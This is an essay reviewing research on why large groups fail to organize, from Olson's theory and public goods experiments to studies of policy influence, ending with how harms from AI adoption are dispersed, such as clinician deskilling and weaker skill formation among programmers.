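Wagner's own argument, as Olson reports it, was that an ambitious politician may propose laws that help consumers or farm laborers simply to win their votes, so a group can gain something without organizing. Olson agreed, and said that his theory explained only why some groups have organizations and others don't. But he thought a glance at the special-interest laws democracies pass was enough to show that organization still matters a good deal. A politician also has to know what would win the group's votes, and an unorganized group has nobody to tell him.

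### Patrons

The political scientist Jack Walker suspected that scholars had paid too much attention to how leaders recruit members and too little to leaders' other sources of money. In 1980 and 1981, he sent questionnaires to 913 national associations that had an interest in public policy and were open to members, and 564 gave usable answers. He left out unions and business corporations because membership in them is not entirely voluntary. His survey therefore cannot test what Olson said about unions, but it covers many of the groups that Olson's theory makes hardest to explain.

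Almost 80 percent of the associations drew their members from a particular occupation or industry. Of the 564, 179 represented people in profit-making work, 201 represented people in government or nonprofit work, and 67 drew on both. The other 117 were citizen groups, open to people in any occupation. Even these attracted many people with a professional connection to the cause, such as foresters and wildlife managers in environmental groups.

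Walker concluded that groups depended even more on money from outside the membership for their founding and survival than on their leaders' success in attracting and keeping members. If a patron, such as a foundation, government agency, firm or rich individual, pays for an office and staff, the group doesn't have to wait for thousands of small contributions. Unions have also been patrons, and helped to pay for the National Council of Senior Citizens and the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights. Union dues, collected partly by compulsion, therefore supported lobbies for other groups that could not have compelled anyone to contribute.

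Walker took his sample from a directory of groups active in Washington, so the survey leaves out groups that never formed and groups that had already failed. Surviving groups may have patrons because patrons keep groups alive, or because patrons prefer to give to groups that already look likely to last.

*Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* surveys people who had founded such groups and disputes any strong version of Walker's claim. Many of the groups had formed at a patron's request, but most had not. Nor had a large number formed in response to the kind of disturbance Truman described. Most existed because an independent and aggressive founder had set them up.

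The disagreement comes partly from differences in the survey questions. A founder can start a group on her own initiative and still need somebody else's money the following year, so Walker's claim about funding can be right even if patrons seldom think of the idea for a group. *Resources and Agendas* (2021), a reassessment of Walker's work, describes his later view that people who share an interest organize in different ways depending on whether they have a ready-made membership to draw on or access to a patron. Poor and scattered people usually lack a ready-made membership, so they depend heavily on patrons. In his article, Walker had warned that associations for disadvantaged people tend to be short-lived if they rely entirely on their members' money and have little but the cause to offer them.

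Patrons solve the free-rider problem by making a group less dependent on its members' contributions, but the group then has less need for the members themselves. An association that depends on a foundation has a reason to choose causes the foundation likes. If the patron loses interest, the members may be left without an organization of their own.

### Who pays for the incentive?

An obvious objection to all of these routes is that somebody must pay for a selective incentive before it can attract any members, so the original problem seems to recur one step earlier.

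Olson acknowledged that compulsory membership cannot explain the first unions, because workers have to organize before they can enforce any rule. He argued that unions started as small groups, which his theory says can organize without compulsion. Once they existed, they could make membership compulsory in their own shops, and they then had good reasons to spread the rule. A firm that pays union wages may not survive against one that doesn't, and nonunion workers in the same trade can replace strikers. This explanation applies only where a large group contains small ones that can gain something by acting alone.

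The law can also make it easier to start organizing. Before the Wagner Act, organizers usually needed enough support to win a strike, which could cost every worker weeks of income. Afterward they needed a majority in an election, and the result could bind everyone. But Congress passed the act before unions had become a major force in politics, so workers did not simply win it for themselves.

Taxpayers paid the Farm Bureau's start-up costs by employing the county agents. An entrepreneur can put up the money himself if he expects the members' later payments to cover it, and a patron can pay without expecting a profit.

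So the theory survives the objection, but the replies imply that a large group's success depends on whether it happens to contain small workshops, share an employer, or interest a foundation, none of which has much to do with how badly its members are being hurt.

### Where Olson expected to be wrong

Olson acknowledged that his theory offered little insight into religious lobbies or philanthropic ones, which work for people other than their own supporters. He could have counted the private feeling of moral worth that donors get from giving, and the guilt felt only by those who fail to give, as selective incentives. But he saw that if every act counts as rational in this sense, no evidence could contradict the theory. He also had no explanation for people who keep working for causes they admit are lost, though he thought they were too few to matter much.

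In a footnote, Olson described a case in which members of a very large group might have good reason to contribute. People who work for a utopia may believe that its benefits are infinite. A tiny share of an infinite benefit is still infinite, and so is the value of a tiny increase in the chance of getting it. A believer could therefore gain by contributing, even as one of millions. Olson doubted that this was the best way to think about utopian groups. The argument also proves too much, because it would justify any sacrifice for any cause that promises an infinite benefit, including two causes with opposite aims. Still, it suggests why people who believe that everything is at stake may behave differently from those who stand to lose $15. The argument should also apply to a loss that people think has no limit.

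Olson also named a result that would count against his theory. The small National Farmers Organization had tried to do without the usual private benefits, advertising that it "insures your income instead of your car." It called on farmers to hold their products off the market until prices rose. Olson expected these "holding actions" to fail for the same reason that farmers do not voluntarily cut their output, and up to 1965 they had failed. If the organization ever succeeded in maintaining farm prices this way without violence or other selective incentives, he wrote, that "would tend to refute the theory offered here." A brief success driven by enthusiasm would not have been enough to refute it, because he accepted that strong emotion could hold even a large union together for a while.

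A large group that wants to organize by any of these routes will need at least some of the following:

- A boundary, so that an organization can tell who belongs and can withhold something from those who don't pay. A licensed profession has one, and so does a factory.
- A meeting place where members see one another often enough to notice who is missing.
- A service to sell on better terms than members could find elsewhere, unless an employer or the law will require them to join.
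- A leader or a payer who will bear the first costs, whether for the sake of a career or because they want the cause to succeed.

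## Do larger groups really do worse?

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto described the trouble with large groups decades before Olson did. He imagined a measure that takes one franc from each of a thousand people and gives a thousand francs to one person. He expected that the one person would work hard for the measure, the thousand would resist weakly, and the one would probably win.

In his example, the losing side has more people and each of them has less at stake. Olson's examples often combined these two differences, so it is easy to blame group size for an effect that comes from the size of each member's stake. Economists and sociologists have since tried to separate the two, first with models and then by paying students to play games in groups of up to a hundred.

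### What one more member adds

Olson concluded that larger groups fall further short of the best amount of a collective good and also obtain less of it in absolute terms. Chamberlin's *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (1974) uses Olson's framework to show that the claim about absolute amounts is not generally true.

When others supply some of a collective good, each member is a little better off and can contribute less herself. If she cuts her contribution by less than the others have given, an extra contributor raises the total. Chamberlin called this the income effect. A congestion effect works against it when members have to divide the good, because each newcomer leaves less for the rest. He concluded that larger groups obtain more of a good that every member can enjoy in full, such as a favorable law, and less of a good they must divide, such as sales in a limited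 market.

Suppose everyone has $100 to split between private spending and a shared good, and each person's welfare is her private spending multiplied by the total spent on the good. Someone on her own would spend $50 on it. In a group of four, each member spends $20, for a total of $80. In a group of a hundred, each spends about 99 cents, for a total of about $99. The total rises with the size of the group, but the best total would be $200 for the group of four and $5,000 for the group of a hundred, so the larger group falls much further short, as Olson said it would.

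The income effect is also likely small in the cases that interested Olson most. It depends on people becoming noticeably richer when others pay, and a law that saves someone $15 hardly does that. Without the income effect, each new contribution replaces an old one. Chamberlin's model also leaves out the fixed cost of getting started. He noted that if members acting separately cannot meet that cost, the group's size is not the reason they fail.

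### A few members who can pay

The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988) argued in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that the effect of group size depends mainly on whether a good costs more to provide when more people enjoy it.

In one of Oliver and Marwell's examples, a university department needs enough shared computer terminals for half its members to work at once. A department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty. A terminal costs $500, and anyone who buys one has to let everybody use it. In the small department, one terminal improves the buyer's access by a tenth, so she would have to value full access at more than $5,000 to buy it. In the large department, the figure is $50,000. Olson is clearly right in this case, but Oliver and Marwell had to invent the sharing rule to get this result, because most goods that cost more for each extra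 user are also easy to withhold from people who don't pay.

A bridge costs the same however many people cross it. Within limits, a lobbying campaign also costs the same however many people benefit, because the relevant cost is the cost to the people who act. Cleaning up pollution costs more when there are more polluters, but persuading a legislature to make them clean it up does not. For goods like these, a person deciding whether to pay has no reason to care how many others will benefit.

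Size can then help a group. Suppose that one computer user in a hundred has both the interest and the money to connect her whole installation to BITNET, an early network linking universities. An installation with ten users has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person. The chance rises to about 63 percent with a hundred users, and an installation with a thousand users almost certainly includes one.

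A larger group may even need fewer contributors. If a software package costs $125 and everyone will give $5, it takes 25 people to buy it, whatever the size of the group. If a few will give much more than the average, the number falls. Oliver and Marwell calculated that with moderately unequal contributions, a group of 100 would need 15 contributors, a group of 1,000 would need nine and a group of 10,000 only seven, because a bigger group is likely to include more generous or richer people. They called the people who together can supply the good a *critical mass*.

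They also cited evidence from outside economics. In a study of the American riots of the 1960s, the number of Black residents in a city was the only thing that seemed to affect the likelihood of disorder. In another, enrollment was the only significant predictor of student protests on a campus. This is good evidence that large populations can act collectively. But if one student in a thousand will start a demonstration, a university with 30,000 students will have more demonstrations than one with 3,000, even if the average student is equally passive at both. Marwell himself had interpreted the campus figures this way.

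Oliver and Marwell conceded more to Olson than the title of their article suggests. They wrote that if everyone's interest and resources are equally small, collective action will generally not happen in a group of any size. They also agreed that it almost never consists of unnoticeable contributions from thousands or millions of isolated people. A few members with unusually large stakes or means usually start it, and they have to be able to find one another. Wealthy people tend to know other wealthy people, and the residents who would lose most from a new expressway live along its route. But ten people scattered at random across a large city, each ready to give six months to the same cause, would probably never meet.

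Once a group has a critical mass of committed people, being large helps it. Those few people can pay for a mass mailing or organize a march, and with more sympathizers, the mailing brings in more small gifts and the march draws a bigger crowd. This work is done by entrepreneurs and patrons, who played a large part in the history of American lobbies.

### When many small efforts are cheap

Groups that work for a collective good usually face opposition. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray modeled a contest between groups and found conditions under which the larger group is stronger even if its members must divide the prize.

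In their model, several groups each want the government to choose a different policy. Members contribute effort, which may be time or money. If group *i* contributes A_i and all the groups together contribute A, its chance of winning is

p_i = A_i / A

The prize may be partly public and partly private. A tariff of 10 percent helps each producer equally however many there are, while an extra billion dollars for a program has to be divided among the people who use it. If λ is the public share of the prize, P the value of a fully public prize, M the value of a fully private one and N_i the number of members, then victory is worth

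w_i = λP + (1 − λ)M / N_i

to each member. A member who contributes effort a_i pays a personal cost v(a_i), so her expected payoff is p_i w_i − v(a_i). She chooses her effort to make this as large as possible, taking everyone else's effort as given. The members therefore still free ride on one another.

The result depends on how steeply that personal cost rises. Esteban and Ray measured this with α, the percentage increase in the cost of one more unit of effort when a person's total effort rises by 1 percent. α is zero if each extra hour is as easy to give as the last, and positive if the hours become harder to spare. It equals 1 when the total cost is proportional to the square of the effort.

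Suppose a group grows by 1 percent and must divide its whole prize among its members. Each member's share falls by about 1 percent. If α is 2, each member cuts her effort by only about half a percent, because that cut makes her last hour of effort about 1 percent less burdensome, matching the fall in her reward. Since the group has 1 percent more members, its total effort rises. If α is below 1, members cut their effort by more than 1 percent and the total falls. When part of the prize is public, each member's share falls more slowly, so a lower α is enough to favor the larger group.

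Applying the formulas to a contest between a group of 10 and a group of 80, with prizes of equal total value if members divide them or of equal value to each member if they don't, gives the larger group these chances of winning:

| Cost of effort | Members divide the prize | Every member enjoys the whole prize |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra hour costs the same (α = 0) | 11% | 50% |
| Cost rises with the square of effort (α = 1) | 50% | 74% |
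| Cost rises with the cube of effort (α = 2) | 67% | 80% |

Olson's result appears in full only in the top left, where each extra bit of effort is no harder than the last and members must divide everything they win. Esteban and Ray thought that effort usually gets harder the more people give. A day has only 24 hours, and people who cannot borrow to pay for lobbying have to give up things that matter more and more to them. Esteban and Ray expected large groups to fight over programs for the poor, who mostly give time, and small groups to fight over tariffs or tax cuts, where rich people give money. They offered this as an informal observation and did not test it.

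Winning more often does not make members of the larger group better off. If the cost of effort rises with its square and members divide the prize, the group of 80 wins as often as the group of 10, but each of its members gets an eighth as much. Esteban and Ray proved that when a prize of fixed total value is fully private, members of larger groups always have lower expected payoffs.

The model assumes that the first moment of effort is no burden, so everybody contributes something. This is a serious weakness when the model is applied to latent groups. In a group of a hundred million, the best contribution for each member might be a few seconds of work, but she would first have to learn that the contest existed and find out where to help. If that takes an hour, she will do nothing. When work becomes much more burdensome the more one person does, sharing it among people who are already involved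 reduces the total burden, but this does little to get people involved in the first place.

### How many have to act?

Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, modeled a group whose members all benefit by the same amount, but only if the number who take part reaches a threshold. Each member knows how much trouble taking part would be for them but not for the others, and for some it would be more trouble than the benefit is worth.

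When nobody organizes a very large group, its chance of success depends on how fast the threshold, meaning the number of active people needed, rises as the group grows. Success becomes almost certain if the threshold rises more slowly than the group's size raised to the power of two-thirds. If it rises faster, the chance of success drops to exactly zero once the group passes a certain size. Suppose a cause needs 100 active people in a town of 1,000. At the borderline rate, a similar cause would need 10,000 in a population of a million. If it still needed a tenth of the population, it would need 100,000, and the threshold would be rising much too fast for people acting separately to succeed. So a petition that needs a fixed number of signatures gets easier as the population grows, while a boycott that needs a fixed share of customers gets harder.

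Even a weak organization can help a good deal. Battaglini and Palfrey described an organizer who cannot pay or punish anyone and only asks who is willing to take part. If too few people volunteer, she tells everyone to stay home, so nobody wastes effort. If more than enough volunteer, she picks the required number by lot. Those she picks have a reason to follow through, because they know the effort will fail if any of them drops out.

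The scheme partly answers Olson's objection to pledges, because an organizer who needs only some of the volunteers can replace anyone who holds out for a bribe. But people still have a reason to claim to be unwilling and leave the work to those who volunteer. Battaglini and Palfrey found that the scheme could help groups with thousands of members even in cases where far larger groups would fail. They concluded that in a country of tens of millions, an organization without coercion would eventually do no better than none if the threshold rises too fast with group size. They also assumed that everybody knows the exact threshold, which is seldom true in a political campaign.

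### Paying students to share

Economists have tested these ideas mainly with the public goods game. In the version used in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994), each player receives 50 tokens each round. A player earns one cent for each token she keeps, while each token she puts in a group account earns every member a fixed fraction of a cent, whether or not they contribute.

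That fraction is the return per contribution. At a return of 0.30, a player who gives a token gives up one cent and gets back 0.3 cents, but in a group of ten the token earns three cents for the group. If everyone gives all their tokens, each player earns $1.50 a round, compared with 50 cents if no one gives. But each player would earn more by keeping her own tokens while the others gave theirs, so a player who cares only about money should give nothing.

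The game lets researchers change the number of players while keeping each player's return the same. In an earlier study, Isaac and Walker compared groups of four and ten. When the return was the same, groups of ten gave at least as large a share as groups of four. They gave less when the larger group also meant a lower return for each member. So players responded to the return rather than to the size of the group.

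A group of ten is still small, and the 1994 study tested groups of up to 100. It included 87 experiments with 1,908 students from economics classes, most of them majoring in other subjects. Laboratories were too small for most of the big groups, and paying so many people was expensive, so most students took part over a computer network for several days and earned up to three extra points on their course average. At a return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of four and ten, while at 0.75 group size made no clear difference.

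The method probably understated how willing students in the large groups were to give. If a student failed to log on for a round, the computer put none of her tokens in the group account, and in the later rounds this happened to more than a third of the students in groups of 100. These groups still contributed roughly 30 to 40 percent of their tokens. Contributions were higher in three sessions that paid 40 people in cash than in the sessions that paid in course credit.

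The students behaved very differently from one another. By the tenth round in groups of 100, 35 to 40 percent of them gave nothing and 15 to 20 percent gave everything. Giving usually declined over time, but more slowly when players knew they had many rounds left. In one game of 60 rounds, contributions fell from 51 percent of the tokens to 19 percent. If players had only been learning that keeping their tokens earned them more, the length of the game should not have affected how fast they learned.

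A return of 0.30 is very high for a group of 100, because each cent given produces 30 cents across the group. When Isaac and colleagues lowered the return to 0.03 in groups of 40, contributions fell sharply. In the one such group that played for cash, contributions were down to about 5 percent by the fifth round and zero by the last.

### A return of two cents

One group is not much evidence. *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) tested low returns more thoroughly, with eight groups in each condition of its main tests. These groups had 60 or 100 members, and the return was two or four cents for each euro contributed. The study connected laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play together. Players could see the other laboratories by video link and had to answer questions about the rules before starting. Each received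 €1.20 a round for ten rounds and was paid in real money. In total, 2,840 people took part, including those in small groups used for comparison.

The small groups had eight members and a return of 25 cents. They behaved much as other small groups had, contributing about 40 percent of their money at the start and about 13 or 14 percent by the end. Weimann and colleagues found that the large groups could provide the good in the same way, even though each member got back almost nothing from her own contribution. This contradicts the simple prediction that large groups will give nothing when individual returns are close to zero.

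Groups of 100 gave more on average than groups of 60 with the same return. Contributions also depended heavily on whether that return was two cents or four per euro. The researchers suggested that people contribute when they can easily see how much everyone would gain if all of them did. In a group of 100 with a return of four cents, full cooperation turns each player's €1.20 into €4.80. In a group of 60 with a return of two cents, it yields only €1.44, a gain that is easy to overlook.

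To measure this, they took the return per contribution and subtracted 1/N, the lowest return at which contributing benefits the group. The result is 0.03 for the group of 100 with the four-cent return and about 0.003 for the group of 60 with the two-cent return. A second series of experiments supported the idea that people give more when this number is higher.

It is unclear how this extends to a whole country. In the earlier example, a citizen who gave $10 to a national campaign got back less than a thousandth of a cent, a return per contribution of 0.00000075. That is more than 25,000 times smaller than two cents on the euro, and by the researchers' measure the gain from cooperating is almost zero. Yet if everyone contributed, each citizen would get back 75 times what she paid, a much better deal than any of the German students had. Even a very large group might contribute if people respond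 to that ratio, but it will not if they respond to the difference the researchers measured. We cannot tell which matters at that scale from experiments in a laboratory with a hundred seats.

The experiments also remove much of what stops real groups from acting. Every player knows that the collective good exists, what it is worth and how to contribute, and giving takes only a few seconds at a keyboard. So the results are strong evidence against the idea that group size alone makes people selfish, but much weaker evidence about whether a hundred million strangers will start a campaign.

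A 2003 meta-analysis of earlier experiments by the economist Jennifer Zelmer supports the same conclusion. She found that people contributed more when the return was higher, when they could talk to one another and when they stayed in the same group from round to round. Group size was not among the factors she found to have a clear effect.

### Giving if others give

Many people who contribute in these games do so only if they think others are giving too, which economists call conditional cooperation. In an experiment in Zurich, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked 44 students how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of their group. About half said they would give more as the others gave more, and about 30 percent said they would give nothing regardless of what the others gave.

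Most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the amount they were matching, which helps to explain why contributions fall over time. When such people see the average after each round, they give a little less than that in the next one, and the average falls again. This can happen even if all of them were willing to keep contributing at the start.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used evidence like this to criticize the prediction that self-interested people will contribute nothing to a large group. She argued that populations contain conditional cooperators and people who will punish free riders at their own expense. In her studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, users had often made their own rules, watched one another and maintained a shared resource for generations. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that only governments or private owners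 can protect such resources, but weaker evidence about latent groups, because people who draw water from the same canal can notice when a neighbor takes too much.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan applied the idea of conditional cooperation to tax enforcement. If people pay their taxes partly because they believe that others do, a highly publicized campaign against tax evasion may backfire by convincing them that cheating is common. An incentive to contribute can therefore make people less willing to contribute. Olson treated penalties mainly as a way to make free riders contribute, and gave less attention to what everyone else might infer about their neighbors from those penalties.

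When people cannot see whether others contribute, a conditional cooperator has to guess. If she guesses that nobody else is helping, she gives nothing, and so do others who make the same guess. They may all be willing to help, but none of them does anything to show the others they are wrong. Hiding contributions can occasionally protect cooperation, since nobody sees it decline. But a cause that has not started has no contributions to hide, and its sympathizers need some evidence that they are not alone.

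Isaac and colleagues suggested that players in their games might give early to encourage others. That would make sense in a group of four. In a group of 100, one player who gives all her tokens raises the average by only one percentage point, which the others could hardly recognize as a signal from her. The high contributions in those groups therefore remain partly unexplained. Outside the laboratory, a march or a public list of supporters can show people many contributions at once, but somebody has to organize it.

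### Whose preferences become policy?

Evidence from real politics is less controlled than laboratory evidence, and it concerns organization and money more than group size. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in national policy between 1981 and 2002. They compared the views of middle-income people, affluent people and major interest groups with whether each change happened within four years.

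After controlling for everyone else's views, Gilens and Page found that affluent people and business groups had substantial influence on policy, while average citizens had little or none. Even when 80 percent of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. This seems to be what Olson would have predicted, because people with middle incomes are a very large group.

But affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, reanalyzed the data and found that the two groups agreed on about nine questions in ten. Where they disagreed, the rich got what they wanted only 53 percent of the time. Average citizens often get their way, although perhaps only because richer people agree with them. That influence would disappear on questions where their interests differ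 from those of the rich.

Neither analysis isolates the effect of group size, because the rich are fewer than the middle class but also have more money. Oliver and Marwell argued that wealthy people win because of their wealth, not because there are few of them.

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues on which lobbyists in Washington were working. The side with more money was only slightly more likely to win, partly because rich and poor organizations were often on the same side. Those who wanted to keep existing policy had the advantage, and on most of the issues policy had not changed after four years.

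This makes money look less powerful than many people assume, but the sample includes only issues that somebody was already lobbying on. A large group that never hired a lobbyist because each member had too little at stake would not have put its concerns on the list. The strength of the status quo protects consumers who already have a good law from an industry that wants to repeal it. But if a harmful practice is already legal, consumers have to get the law changed, and the industry can win by delaying.

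Large unorganized groups sometimes get new laws. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), Gunnar Trumbull argued that diffuse interests, such as those of consumers, have often done well in rich democracies. An industry that openly asks for a favor looks selfish, so its opponents can gain an advantage by claiming to speak for the public. Diffuse interests won when officials, activists or some of the firms involved formed a coalition around a policy that people could accept as fair. Olson's critic Richard Wagner had made a related point about politicians who court the votes of people with no lobby.

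Trumbull's cases show that a weakly organized public can win, which one would not expect from the simplest reading of Olson. They don't establish how often this happens, because nobody can count the diffuse interests that never found an ally. In his account, too, somebody still has to notice the interest, describe it in public and bring the coalition together, though a larger public makes that work more rewarding.

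The number of people who have suffered a loss is a poor guide to whether they will act. Suppose that two groups of a million people each lose about a billion dollars. In the first, everyone loses $1,000. In the second, a thousand people lose $900,000 each and everyone else loses $100. The second group is much more likely to produce a campaign, especially if those thousand people know one another, and the campaign may well help the other 999,000. The first group will probably need an outside organizer and a way for members to see that others have begun to help.

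## In what ways are people harmed by AI dispersed?

Olson's model assumes that people know what they have lost, as both groups of a million people in the last example did. People harmed by AI can fail to act because nobody has noticed the harm, in which case there is no campaign to free ride on.

People often call the harms of AI diffuse. The word can mean at least seven different things:

- Each person loses only a little.
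- People don't know that they have lost anything.
- They know about their own loss, but not who else shares it.
- No person or firm is clearly to blame.
- The loss comes long after the decision that caused it.
- Some people will lose, but nobody can tell beforehand who they are.
- The product that harms people also gives them something they want.

Olson's algebra describes cases where each person's loss is small. It explains little about the other kinds of dispersal, which can stop people from acting even when each person has a great deal at stake. Those kinds also need different remedies. For example, a foundation can make up for small stakes by paying for an office, but that does little for people who don't know they need one.

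### Noticing the injury

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to an open dispute into three steps. People *name* an injury when they recognize that an experience has harmed them. They *blame* when they hold another person or an organization at fault and believe that something could be done about it. They *claim* when they take the complaint to whoever they think is responsible and ask for a remedy. A dispute begins when the other side refuses, or delays so long that it amounts to a refusal.

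Their main example is asbestos. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when the workers began to see their condition as a problem. In Olson's terms they were well placed to act, because they shared a workplace and each had a great deal to lose. But they saw no reason to organize as long as they thought of bad lungs as part of the job.

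According to Felstiner and his coauthors, only a small fraction of injuries become disputes, and most of the others drop out early. People don't see that they have been hurt, or they see it but blame nobody, or they complain to friends but never to the person responsible. Felstiner and his coauthors suspected that naming, the step of recognizing an injury, was the most important. It is also the hardest to study, because a researcher who asks workers about their breathing may cause them to start worrying about it. The article illustrates its framework with examples but does not test it, so it doesn't show how much each step matters for any particular harm.

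People often don't blame anyone else for an injury because they blame themselves. Someone who thinks an injury was her own fault is less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to complain if she does. Other misfortunes seem to be nobody's fault. Felstiner and colleagues gave the weather and perhaps inflation as examples of things people complain about without having a grievance against anyone. Olson attributed the public's silence about inflation to free riding, but people may also have been silent because they did not know whom to confront.

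When AI harms someone, there are usually several parties to blame. If an office stops hiring junior staff, an unsuccessful applicant could blame the company that trained the model, the employer that bought it, the rival firm whose lower prices pushed the employer to buy it, or the customers who preferred those prices. Each of them can blame another with some justification, and the applicant may well conclude instead that her résumé was weak.

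A person who has named an injury and found someone to blame may still think she is the only one harmed. Whether she learns of others depends partly on whom she knows. Friends who all know one another are more likely to respond as a group, while friends who don't will probably each give her separate advice about her own case.

In another of the article's examples, police strip-searched a woman during a routine traffic stop, and she won damages from the department. When she described the case on a Chicago television program, hundreds of women called the station with similar stories. They had suffered a serious wrong and had little doubt about who had committed it. A single broadcast showed them that they were not alone, so this kind of dispersion can be easy to overcome. It probably helped that the injury was a distinct event, which a viewer could recognize at once as having happened to her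 too.

Felstiner and colleagues concluded that legal aid and cheaper courts help people who already have a claim. If poor or isolated people tend to drop out at the naming stage, making it easier to sue mainly gives a further advantage to people who could already complain.

### Harm without a plaintiff

Some harms may have no individual victim who could take the first step. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), a study of European law, distinguished three kinds of harm using the example of a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with people of color. A person the system wrongly singles out suffers an individual harm. The sum of these individual harms is a collective harm. Everyone, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha called damage to that interest a societal harm and argued that it is more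 than the sum of the individual harms.

In principle, European law mostly relies on individuals to challenge harmful uses of AI, and they must show that a practice violated their own rights or damaged their own interests. Smuha identified three reasons why people often don't bring a challenge. The *knowledge gap* problem is that AI systems are opaque, so a person may never learn that one has harmed her and would struggle to prove it if she did. The *threshold* problem is that the harm may be too small to be worth challenging. The *egocentrism* problem is that people agree to a practice because they benefit from it, which may leave others unprotected. For instance, a person who gives a company her data in return for a free service may help it target somebody else who never agreed to this.

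These three problems correspond to people not knowing about a loss, losing only a little, and gaining from the product that causes the loss. Smuha identified them by analyzing legal examples and did not measure how common they are.

It is debatable whether societal harm is a separate kind of harm. An economist might argue that fair courts and honest elections are collective goods, and that each citizen's interest in them can go into Olson's formula like any other. This seems right for predicting whether people will organize, because either way each citizen has a small share in something everyone enjoys. The distinction matters more in lawsuits. If a city's judges come to rely on software they don't understand, a citizen who has never been on trial is worse off but has no grounds to sue.

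### When nobody knows who will lose

Suppose that an employer with 100 workers plans to introduce an AI system. Sixty of the workers will gain $10,000 each, because they will get more done and earn more. The other forty will lose $20,000 each. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody knows who will be in which group. Each worker therefore expects

0.6 × $10,000 − 0.4 × $20,000 = −$2,000

Each worker's expected loss is $2,000, a tenth of what the actual losers will lose. If stopping the plan would cost $15,000, a worker who knew she was going to lose $20,000 would gain by paying the whole cost herself, and the workers would be what Olson called a privileged group. But no worker would spend $15,000 to avoid an expected loss of $2,000. The total net loss is $200,000 in both cases, so uncertainty about who will bear it is enough to leave no one willing to pay the whole cost.

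After the system has run for a year, forty people will know that they have lost $20,000 and will have good reason to fight, but the money will be gone, and perhaps their jobs too. The other sixty will know that they have gained $10,000 and will have a reason to oppose them.

The example adapts an argument from Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991), which tries to explain why countries often reject reforms, such as lower tariffs, that would make most people better off. In its first example, 60 people in 100 would gain from a reform and 40 would lose the same amount. Forty of the winners know they will gain. The remaining 60 people know only that 20 of them will gain, so each is twice as likely to lose as to gain. They all vote no, and the reform fails 60 to 40. Fernandez and Rodrik thought this could explain why businesses in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade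 reforms, then became their strongest defenders after authoritarian governments imposed them.

Their conclusion that uncertainty makes people resist change is consistent with the example of the 100 workers. If those workers could vote on the AI system, all 100 would vote against it, even though 60 of them would have gained, but each would oppose it only mildly. Uncertainty can therefore make opposition broader but weaker. This helps opponents in a referendum, but not when they have to fund a campaign or hire a lawyer, because that depends on how much each person is willing to spend.

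Fernandez and Rodrik assumed that the existing arrangement would continue unless a majority approved the change. AI adoption mostly goes ahead unless someone stops it, and employers don't usually hold a vote before they buy software. Using the model to explain weak resistance to AI therefore extends it beyond what Fernandez and Rodrik claimed.

They also showed that uncertainty can lead people to accept a change that will hurt most of them. A dollar version of their second example might have 30 people in 100 gaining $3,000 each and 70 losing $670 each. Ten of the winners know who they are. Of the other 90 people, 20 will also win, but nobody knows which, so each expects to gain about $150 and everyone votes yes. Fernandez and Rodrik pointed out that voters can reverse a change they regret but never find out what a rejected change would have done for them, so the two thought uncertainty favored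 the status quo in the long run.

In a comment on *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone (2004) replied that a change may last longer than this suggests, because people adapt to it. Once they have moved into the kinds of work it rewards, they have a reason to vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known from the start how they would fare. Someone who has spent two years building her job around an AI system may defend it even though she would have preferred that it never arrived.

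The workers' opposition is also fragile. A worker who puts her own chance of gaining at 70 percent instead of 60 expects to gain $1,000. If every worker believes she is a little more adaptable than her colleagues, nobody will object to the plan. But many people dread a large loss more than its expected cost would suggest, and might oppose the plan even if they expected to gain slightly. The arithmetic can't determine which reaction is more common.

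### Skills that people lose or never learn

Some of the clearest evidence that people can lose a skill by working with AI comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after.

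The drop is large, and the doctors were experienced. But the study compares two periods and assigned no doctors to work without the software throughout, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. The clinics carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the software, and busier doctors may miss more. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which they could perhaps correct.

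If the effect is real, it shows that a harm can be dispersed and still be serious. A patient whose doctor misses a growth could die of it. She would not know about the miss at the time, and if she fell ill years later, she could hardly trace her cancer to a habit her doctor had picked up from using AI. The doctor cannot see what he has missed either, and the decline in detection appears only when someone compares hundreds of examinations.

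People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and a web search. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI.

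The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time, partly because some participants spent many minutes writing questions for it. But everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 who worked without it ran out of time.

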